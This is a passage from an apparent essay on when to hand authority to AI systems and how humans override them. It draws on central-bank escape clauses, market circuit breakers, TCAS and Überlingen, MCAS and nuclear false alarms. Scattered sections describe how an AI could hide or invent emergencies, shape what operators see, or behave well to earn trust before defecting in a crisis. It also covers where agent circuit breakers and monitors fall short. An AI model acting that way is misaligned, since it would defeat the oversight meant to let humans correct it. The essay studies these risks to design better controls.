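The best override cost falls slowly as extreme losses grow. Higher stakes make the operator more willing to override the AI, so a fixed cost already restrains it more. When extreme mistakes are 100 times as harmful, an override cost of 0.09 keeps the AI within 0.03 gigawatts of what the operator wants in an extreme failure.

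In the lower rows, having some override matters far more than its exact cost. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the operator's tendency to cut too little under pressure, which no override can correct.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, measure a central bank's independence by the weight its aims receive in setting policy. In their model, the bank should be less independent or less conservative when shocks to the economy are more variable, and large shocks therefore more frequent. Their data from nineteen industrial countries give this little support, since the only statistically significant influence was how much a country gains from unexpected inflation.

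Someone also has to penalize overrides. Lohmann argues that this role falls to an audience that notices when a government breaks its commitment. Voters can punish a government severely, but they can't easily tell a justified override from an unjustified one. Experts can tell the difference and excuse the justified ones, but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its monetary targets without losing its reputation, because it explained the reasons to specialists who understood them. An operator might similarly have to justify each override to a board of engineers, which could waive the penalty if the emergency was real.

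### Paying to check that the situation is extreme

So far we have assumed that the operator can see how bad the situation is. If only the AI knows, it can claim an emergency to get around its limits. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who can pay to learn the true state. As in the standard model, the agent wants a higher action than the principal does.

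Halac and Yared prove that a rule they call a "threshold with an escape clause" is best when checks are cheap enough. Under this rule, the agent chooses freely up to a cap and can ask for a check if it wants to go higher. If the check shows that the state is above a second threshold, the agent takes the action that is best for the principal. If the agent asked without good reason, the principal penalises it, for example by imposing an action it likes less.

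An escape clause also allows a tighter cap. In the uniform model with a bias of 0.1, the best cap without an escape clause is 0.9. Suppose the operator checks every state above 0.8. The cap then has to suit only the states up to 0.8, so she can lower it to 0.7. If each check adds 0.005 to her loss, her expected loss still falls from 0.0087 to 0.0077. If a check adds more than 0.01, checking raises her expected loss, because the AI's ordinary mistake adds only 0.01.

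The gain is much larger when the cap would block a necessary action. In the earlier example of an unprecedented failure, the cap led to a loss of 0.2025. An escape clause would reduce this to 0.02, the loss from the check itself. The cap would then be worthwhile unless such failures came more often than about once in five or six decisions, compared with about once in 90 without the clause.

Checking every case is never best, however little effort the checks take. An AI biased toward cutting too much has no reason to understate a failure's severity, so the operator can let it make the smallest cuts unchecked.

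When checks are more expensive, Halac and Yared find that checking only intermediate claims can be better. This saves the cost of checking the highest claims, but the agent then takes too high an action in those states, which makes the arrangement unattractive if those states are the catastrophic ones. The principal must also commit in advance to outcomes that she would later want to change. If she can't commit, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever checking is worthwhile.

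Trade agreements use the same structure. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how members of the World Trade Organization can set any tariff below an agreed cap but must verify their circumstances to go above it. A trade dispute can wait for an investigation, but if an overloaded transformer would fail before the check was finished, the AI could not exceed its cap in time to prevent the failure.

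### Which party should take over

An escape clause can give decisions in extreme situations to the human or to the AI. Giving them to the human makes sense when she has hours or days to decide, knows things the AI doesn't, and trusts the AI only in familiar cases. A new kind of failure that forces a choice between two hospitals might meet all three conditions.

Handing extreme situations to the AI makes sense when there are only seconds to act, when its sensors detect the danger reliably, and when the emergency action is narrow enough to test. Automatic ground-collision recovery, for example, takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Under this arrangement, the human makes all the ordinary decisions, which keeps her in practice but wastes the AI's knowledge on those decisions. With a bias of 0.1, the loss per ordinary decision is 0.0208 higher under advice than under delegation.

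In an emergency, having time to act can matter more than competence. Suppose the AI causes a disaster in one emergency in 50 and a human with enough time causes one in 200, but in 30% of emergencies the damage occurs before the human can act.

| Who decides in emergencies | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Human always | 30.4% |
| AI always | 2.0% |
| Human if there is time, otherwise AI | 0.95% |

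The best rule for moving authority depends on how severe the emergency is and how much time is left, and it works only if somebody can tell how much time that is. If only seconds remain and the operator doesn't trust the AI, moving authority between them won't help. The operator instead needs physical limits or a simple automatic response that engineers chose beforehand.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

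On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. The next year, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the financial industry adopted rules that stop all trading after a large fall, to give people time to take in information.

Under the American rule in force in 2020, trading halts depended on how far the S&P 500, a broad stock index, fell from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stopped it for another 15. Neither halt applied from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closed, and each could happen only once a day. A fall of 20% closed the market until the next day.

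The rule temporarily takes authority away from traders, many of which are computer programs, without giving it to anyone else. Its trigger is a public number that no single trader can easily fake, and nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified.

The first halt, on October 27, 1997, didn't stop the fall. According to a staff report by the US government's Working Group on financial markets, trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, and prices fell rapidly until a 550-point loss triggered a second halt. Traders may have rushed to sell before the second halt, which economists call the magnet effect, or prices might have fallen anyway.

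That day also exposed a fault in the trigger. It was a fixed number of points, so it had become far more sensitive as the market rose. A fall of 350 points would have been about 16% of the index just before the 1987 crash, but less than 5% by 1997. Regulators switched to percentages in 1998.

The breakers did not trigger again until March 2020, when they stopped trading four times during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) studied these halts and found that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. Traders also tended to hold back just before a halt, which is evidence against a magnet effect. These findings are encouraging, but the WFE represents the exchanges that run the breakers, all four halts came from one crisis, and prices might have settled without the halts.

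Trading pauses on individual stocks show how unevenly triggers can fire over time. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that these pauses affected 1.4% of listed stocks in January 2020 and over 28% in March. If each pause had required a human to take over, a team large enough for January would have had to cover about 20 times as many stocks in March. An operator who supervises many AI systems could face the same problem in a regional emergency.

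A circuit breaker for AI would be easiest to justify where stopping is safe. A stock market can close for 15 minutes without destroying anything, although some investors will lose money because they can't trade. A circuit breaker would be harder to justify for a power grid, which has to keep running while its operators decide what to do.

### How escape clauses fail

An AI has a reason to hide an emergency if it would lose authority in one, and to invent an emergency if it would gain authority. In Halac and Yared's model, the AI has to ask for a check before it can go above its cap, so the checks detect invented emergencies. They miss hidden emergencies because nobody asks for a check when everything looks normal.

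Hidden information can protect decision-makers even when there is no penalty for overriding them. In Geraats's model, the central bank sees shocks to the money market that the government can't see. If the bank does something unusual, the government doesn't know whether the bank is pursuing its own aims or responding to a shock. If the government overrides the bank, it may choose the wrong policy because it doesn't know about the shock. The government therefore intervenes less. Geraats gives the example of Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, whose "monetary veil" of 1979 helped keep Congress from intervening while he brought down inflation.

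An AI that controls what the operator sees could gain independence in the same way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can acquire real authority even if managers formally sign off. One remedy is to base the trigger on instruments that the AI can't alter. Geraats also finds that the government intervenes sooner when it is less certain of the bank's aims, because it then attributes more of any unusual policy to those aims. This suggests that an operator who is unsure of an AI's aims would override it more readily, even if the AI told her nothing new about the grid.

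Writing the trigger is also difficult. A precise trigger, such as a given fall in voltage, misses dangers that its designers didn't foresee, while a vague one is easy to abuse. Halac and Yared recount that until 2010, Germany could exceed its borrowing limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could mean many things. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve its use and adopt a plan to reduce the extra debt.

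Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, make a similar complaint about Britain, where the Treasury may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances". They argue that people are unlikely to agree on what counts as extreme, so an opportunistic government can intervene when nothing extreme has happened. They also doubt that a government could choose both the central banker's preferences and the override cost as precisely as Lohmann's results require.

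Their alternative, which has no trigger, is to have two policymakers serve overlapping terms without the public knowing which of them care only about inflation. An opportunist who has just joined the committee votes for low inflation when shocks are small, in order to build a reputation, but responds to a large shock because keeping the reputation is no longer worth the loss. That flexibility is useful in a central bank, but the same incentive is alarming in a misaligned AI, which could behave well on ordinary days to earn trust and stop when an extreme situation gave it more to gain. Its good record in ordinary situations would then be a poor reason to give it authority in emergencies.

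A human who takes over only in emergencies gets little practice. If an AI makes 50 decisions a day and the trigger fires once in 10,000 decisions, a human takes over about once every 200 days. If ten operators share the work, each takes over about once in five and a half years. To stay in practice, the operators could make one in 50 ordinary decisions themselves, using the AI's advice. With a bias of 0.1, this would add only about 0.0004 to the average loss per decision. The practice would keep them familiar with the controls, though ordinary decisions may teach them little about extreme ones.

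Finally, an override can be too easy to use. In the standard model, if an operator can freely correct the AI's choice for its known bias, delegation turns back into advice. With a bias of 0.1, each correction reduces her loss by 0.01, so this happens whenever the override itself adds a loss smaller than that.

The override cost must therefore be at least 0.01, but low enough for her to stop a disaster. If a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 and the override cost is 1, she will override whenever she thinks the chance of disaster is above about one in 1,000. Catastrophic losses make a suitable override cost easier to choose, because many values protect ordinary delegation and still let her act on a serious warning.

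### Triggers for AI agents

AI developers have begun to propose similar rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for AI agents that assign tasks to people and to one another. The response to a failure depends mainly on whether the task is reversible. If a reversible task fails, the system may automatically give it to another agent. If an irreversible and highly critical task fails, the system must stop at once or pass the problem to a human.

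They also propose "algorithmic circuit breakers" for the permissions that let agents use tools and data. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels the permissions of that agent and any agents further down the chain. Unlike a stock-market halt, this targets a particular agent and the agents working for it.

Both triggers have weaknesses when the harm is catastrophic. A rule that responds to a failed task comes too late if the first failure is the disaster. A reputation score is based on past behaviour, so it wouldn't reveal an AI that had behaved well until the disaster. Detecting suspicious behaviour could give an earlier warning, but the detector has to recognise a kind of misconduct that may be new to it.

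Triggers can also fire too often. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a task could pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, or that one failure could set off a wave of reassignments. They suggest waiting periods before agents can bid for a task again, and higher fees for frequent reassignment. On a grid, a waiting period could stop control from switching between the AI and the operator every few seconds. But it could also leave the wrong one in charge if a second failure followed.

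Tomašev and colleagues recognise that urgent cases need responses planned in advance. For the overloaded grid, engineers would have to decide which switches should open if the AI lost its permissions halfway through disconnecting a district. Cancelling the permissions would stop the AI without reducing the current in the lines.

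## Human overrides of collision-avoidance systems

Aviation has some of the best evidence on what happens when a person and an automatic system disagree seconds before a disaster, because flight recorders show what each did. Some pilots have collided with another aircraft after overruling a correct system, and others have died struggling against one that was wrong.

### How TCAS chooses a direction

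Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. As a backup, large airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the controllers. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, radio devices that report altitude, and tracks the distance to each aircraft. It divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate how many seconds remain before the two aircraft are closest.

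The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists how early TCAS alerts a crew. At cruising altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds they get an instruction such as "climb, climb". Near the ground the thresholds fall to 25 and 15 seconds, and below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no instructions.

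TCAS issues an instruction only if the aircraft are also close in altitude, or about to be. To choose a direction, it projects its own aircraft's path for a climb and for a descent, each at 1,500 feet a minute, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and then the mildest manoeuvre that leaves a safe gap. It repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen or reverse the instruction.

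If both aircraft climbed, they could still collide, so TCAS has to give them opposite instructions. The first TCAS to choose a direction sends its choice to the other aircraft, which takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. Each crew's safety then depends on what the other crew does, because a pilot who descends when TCAS calls for a climb makes the other crew's correct response dangerous too.

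### The collision at Überlingen

On January 31, 2001, a Japanese controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS instructed it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller while the other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending as its own TCAS instructed. Both crews swerved at the last moment and none of the 677 people on the two aircraft died, although EUROCONTROL reports that the manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

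Seventeen months later, the same conflict of instructions led to a collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen in southern Germany. At night, a Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. This timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

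| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS calls for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS calls for the Boeing to descend faster, and it does |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
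| 8 | TCAS calls for the Tupolev to climb faster, but it keeps descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller had less information than either aircraft's TCAS. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and was busy with a flight approaching another airport. He didn't know that TCAS had given any instructions, and his radar picture, which refreshed every 12 seconds, didn't clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

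The Tupolev's crew would have done better to ignore both instructions. The Boeing took about 12 seconds to reach the descent rate that TCAS first called for. If it had held that rate and the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed more than 600 feet below.

The BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. International guidance left pilots free to use their own judgment. The investigators agreed in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but added that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

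The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground still take priority over TCAS. Once the crew report the instruction, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft.

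The collision also exposed a fault in TCAS. The version on both aircraft could reverse its instructions if one crew disobeyed, but only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. At Überlingen both aircraft descended at nearly the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. A correction was proposed in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped to test it. Europe did not require the correction on existing large aircraft until December 2015. EUROCONTROL counted eight more European cases of the same fault in the five years after the collision.

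### How often pilots comply

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS instructions correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, a study of radar data from nine million flight hours, classified only 38% of the instructions as followed. For another 58%, pilots either didn't follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction.

Those figures depend on the scoring method. The method in EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide allows for the time a descending aircraft needs before it can climb, and covers initial instructions that required a response and lasted at least 8 seconds. Pilots had responded correctly to 55% of these after 8 seconds and 54% after 12. These are the newest figures, but they come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). Some of the other responses were merely too weak or too strong, so 45% is not the rate at which pilots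 deliberately overrule TCAS.

The results for "climb" and "descend" are more worrying. FlightGlobal reports that pilots' compliance with them never exceeded 30% and that up to 22% of responses were in the opposite direction, which was the mistake at Überlingen. Radar data can't show why a pilot went the wrong way. EUROCONTROL also acknowledged that it couldn't directly determine from the study how much safety suffered.

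*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment with more favourable results. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an instruction's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

Most pilots get little practice at following TCAS instructions. Over central Europe, TCAS gives an instruction about once every 7,250 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see one roughly every ten years. Many instructions also look unnecessary, because in more than two thirds of European cases the aircraft are still as far apart as the controllers' rules require when the instruction comes. A pilot might reasonably conclude that most instructions are false alarms, but can't tell in time which ones are.

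Ignoring even a few TCAS instructions could greatly increase the risk of collision. In simulations, the current TCAS logic reduces that risk to 4.9% of what it would be without the system. Out of 1,000 encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, about 49 still would. If pilots ignored one instruction in ten at random and kept to their original paths, the number would rise to about 144. To improve on TCAS, pilots would have to pick out the few cases in which it fails.

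Manufacturers have responded by automating more of the manoeuvre. On newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can follow the collision-avoidance instruction while the pilots monitor it. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and a third of A320-family aircraft had this function switched on. Automation may not help equally in every case. Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it when an aircraft had to climb through the other's altitude.

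Another remedy is to give pilots fewer unnecessary instructions. In simulations, ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS that Europe approved in 2025, gave about 60% fewer than TCAS. It was also about 47% safer when one of the pilots didn't follow an instruction.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot who is distracted or has lost consciousness in a tight turn can fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in both cases. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, the recovery requires no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

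The system acts at the last instant, which keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second, and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity uses about 210 metres. An automatic system can therefore wait until the aircraft is slightly more than 210 metres above the ground. If a pilot needs two seconds to react to a warning, the warning has to come at 460 metres. Pilots who deliberately dive below that height would hear it often, even when they were about to pull up themselves.

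This is why automatic action can cause fewer nuisance activations than a warning. The designers also ranked their aims for the system: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then prevent crashes. Pilots would soon switch off a system that pulled up too early during combat training.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of those pilots had lost consciousness (Jackman 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*), so no warning could have saved him. The F-16 is the main aircraft that uses the system, and crashes into terrain account for three quarters of its pilot deaths. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

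Airliners rely on terrain warnings instead, and these have worked well. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, credits them with a 98% fall in airline crashes of this kind over two decades. Airliners seldom fly close to terrain on purpose, so a warning can come early without becoming a nuisance, and two pilots are usually there to respond.

### An automatic function that was wrong

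The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the best-known case against letting an automatic function act alone. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft's manuals did not mention MCAS. The day before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, had met the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail surface.

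By the time an Ethiopian Airlines flight had a similar fault on March 10, 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

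The pilots could override MCAS, but only if they identified the fault amid several alarms and acted before the aircraft became too hard to control. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Doing nothing was fatal because MCAS kept acting on the faulty reading.

Boeing has redesigned MCAS, the software that can automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down, which makes it less urgent for pilots to override it. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the measured angle becomes too steep, and its effect is limited so that pilots can counter it by pulling back on the controls.

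### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking allows a more direct comparison of advice and action. In 2017, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared police reports on cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50% fewer. The drivers and cars may have differed in other ways, but one would expect this result when a driver has only a second or two to respond.

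False activations are a serious problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets 10,000 harmless situations for every dangerous one. If it brakes wrongly in one of every 1,000 harmless situations, it will brake wrongly ten times for each real emergency. Braking for no reason is also dangerous, since the car behind may not stop in time.

In 2019 American regulators began investigating about 550,000 Nissan Rogues after complaints that the cars braked for no apparent reason. Nissan had received reports of such braking at railway crossings and under low traffic lights. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a single software update had given them all a fault that could make them brake unexpectedly.

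Turning off the automatic response can be worse. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after detecting an imminent collision, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking at a phone. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before, so only 0.2 seconds were left to act when the delay ended.

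### When an override helps

The value of an override depends on how often the system is wrong and how well its operator can tell when it is. Suppose an automatic system would cause a disaster in one emergency in 100, and its operator stops it in 90% of those cases. If every mistaken override also causes a disaster, she reduces the number of disasters only if she overrides fewer than about 0.9% of the system's correct actions. For a system that is wrong half the time, the limit rises to 90%. An operator therefore has much more reason to override a system whose sensors disagree than one that is working normally.

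Someone who overrides the system also needs information that it lacks. The crews in Japan could see each other's aircraft, and that saved them after the controller's instruction had put them in danger. But people can misread what they see. Before a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the helicopter's crew had said they had the airliner in sight. The aircraft were too low for TCAS to give an instruction. According to Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*, an MIT simulation tested several systems on the same flight paths, and only a new system for helicopters consistently avoided the collision.

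Even good information doesn't help people who have no time to use it. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the instruction to climb and spent some of them discussing it. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot almost no time, so its designers had to decide in advance what should happen if the pilot did nothing. People who judge missile warnings may have several minutes and a second set of sensors, so they have a better chance of catching a false alarm.

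This evidence supports giving an automatic system priority when its task is as narrow as that of TCAS. Engineers can define a collision exactly, list every instruction TCAS can give, and simulate millions of encounters. They still missed the fault in its reversal logic, which was present in every aircraft with that version. A device that only disconnects an overloaded transformer is similar, if it has independent sensors and a good test record.

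A general AI system that runs the whole grid is much harder to test. It can take many more kinds of action, and there may be no agreed measure of success when it chooses which districts lose power. It could also fail for reasons other than a faulty sensor. Unlike TCAS, it might have aims that lead it to hide a problem from the operator.

The lesson about coordination does apply to AI systems. If AI systems on neighbouring grids agree that one will cut demand while the other supplies more power, an operator who reverses her grid's part of the plan could cause both grids to fail. She may still need to do so if her AI is faulty, but the other grid's AI must be notified immediately and be able to change its own response. The Boeing's TCAS kept issuing instructions to descend because its logic couldn't adjust to the Tupolev's descent.

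## Human judgment in missile warning and nuclear launch decisions

Several times during the Cold War, computers indicated a nuclear attack and people correctly judged the warnings false. These cases are probably the most famous argument for keeping humans in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, the system would give about 1,000 false alarms and detect one real attack, so only about 1 in 1,001 alarms would be real.

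A second sensor that works on a different principle might detect 99% of attacks and also give one false alarm a year. If each false alarm lasts ten minutes, false alarms from the two sensors will overlap by chance only about once in 26,000 years.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1 in 1,001 |
| The second sensor is working and shows nothing | About 1 in 100,000 |
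| Both sensors report an attack | 96% |
| Both report an attack, but 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also affect the second | 9% |
| One sensor reports an attack on a day when the chance of an attack is 1% | 78% |

The second sensor helps a great deal only if the two rarely fail for the same reason. The last row is the most worrying because a single faulty sensor could be convincing in a severe crisis.

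In the American warning system, satellites scanned for the heat of a rocket motor and radars then tracked the missile, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers, and none led to a "missile attack conference", which includes the president.

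The first of the four, on October 3, 1979, shows the value of a second sensor. A radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memo written that day, Odom (1979) describes wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted moment of impact began to pass, and the duty officer decided not to bring in the president's senior advisers. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

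### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack because simulated data from a test had entered the live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the satellites showed no launches. The radars showed nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack wasn't real.

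By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), later reported that four months of tests had not reproduced the exact fault.

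The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called NORAD, which had seen no launches, and then checked the data directly from the sensors, which also showed none. The numbers on the displays changed without any logical pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Hart and Goldwater report that staff at all the command posts recognised the error within minutes.

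A faulty chip had been writing 2s instead of zeros in the messages NORAD sent to test its communication lines. To find the fault, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration three days later, which set off the same alarm and sent bomber crews to their aircraft again.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. In Gates's account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported first about 250 missiles and then 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling him when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The 2,200 figure fits June better because the chip was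 producing 2s.

Hart and Goldwater conclude that the June alarms brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, GAO, says that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators seem right that a launch was still several steps away, since no conference with the president took place. But that may partly reflect good timing. The Archive reports political scientist Scott Sagan's view that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

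These cases are weaker evidence for human judgment than they first appear. The officers compared NORAD's summary with the original sensor data, and a simple program could have done the same. NORAD's repairs included software that checked outgoing messages against the data behind them. Independent data, together with a rule that nobody would launch until they had checked it, prevented a mistaken launch.

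### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov's case depended more on judgment. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, he was commanding a bunker near Moscow whose staff checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight reflected off high clouds had falsely triggered the satellite's infrared sensors.

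The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders up to 30 minutes' warning, while the radars could give about 15. Petrov therefore had to make his assessment before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. In an interview with RFE/RL, he also described "a funny feeling in my gut". His superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him over paperwork.

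Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war singlehandedly, contrary to the popular story. He couldn't launch anything, and at least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, which they might have received automatically. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after an attack had landed, so even an alarm that everyone believed would probably have led only to a preliminary order that made retaliation possible. Still, Petrov didn't know what his superiors would do, and confirming the alarm would have made their job harder at a very tense time.

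His reasoning used knowledge about the world that the warning software lacked. A modern AI system could have that knowledge too and might have given the same answer. His rule of thumb, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, is also less safe than it was. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official on developing "rationally employable, limited options". An officer who relied on the rule could now dismiss a real attack.

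### Why the record looks so good

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that individual decisions, often against protocol, have "on several occasions saved the day". But only false alarms that people caught could become famous near misses, since one that started a nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. Errors that software removes before anyone sees them don't become famous either, so the record understates what the software gets right.

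Even without this selection, the sample is tiny. Four correct decisions out of four show with 95% confidence only that people get fewer than 53% of such cases wrong, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack on a country with a warning system, so there is no evidence on how often officers would dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater worried about this and asked whether the officers, who seemed confused after the June alarm, could have handled a real attack that followed a stray signal.

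The forum essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* offers a partial reply, citing industrial studies that find roughly 100 to 3,000 near misses for each accident. It argues from these that the absence of nuclear war need not be a selection effect. The argument is fair, but industrial data are a poor guide to how often nuclear near misses lead to war.

### When people got it wrong

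On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had identified it as a fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread accurate data.

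In this case, the Vincennes crew made the mistake. Their situation matched the last row of the table, where an attack seems likely and weak evidence is enough to convince people. An automatic rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the airliner, although an enemy who learned the rule could have exploited it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles. On March 23, a battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace. They fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, Patriots shot down an American Navy fighter after the system classified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later found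 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The Patriot crews had the authority to refuse, just as Petrov had the authority to report a false alarm, but the crews lacked time and a second source of information. A human in that position adds little safety because she can only repeat the computer's judgment.

### Deadlines and forces that can survive

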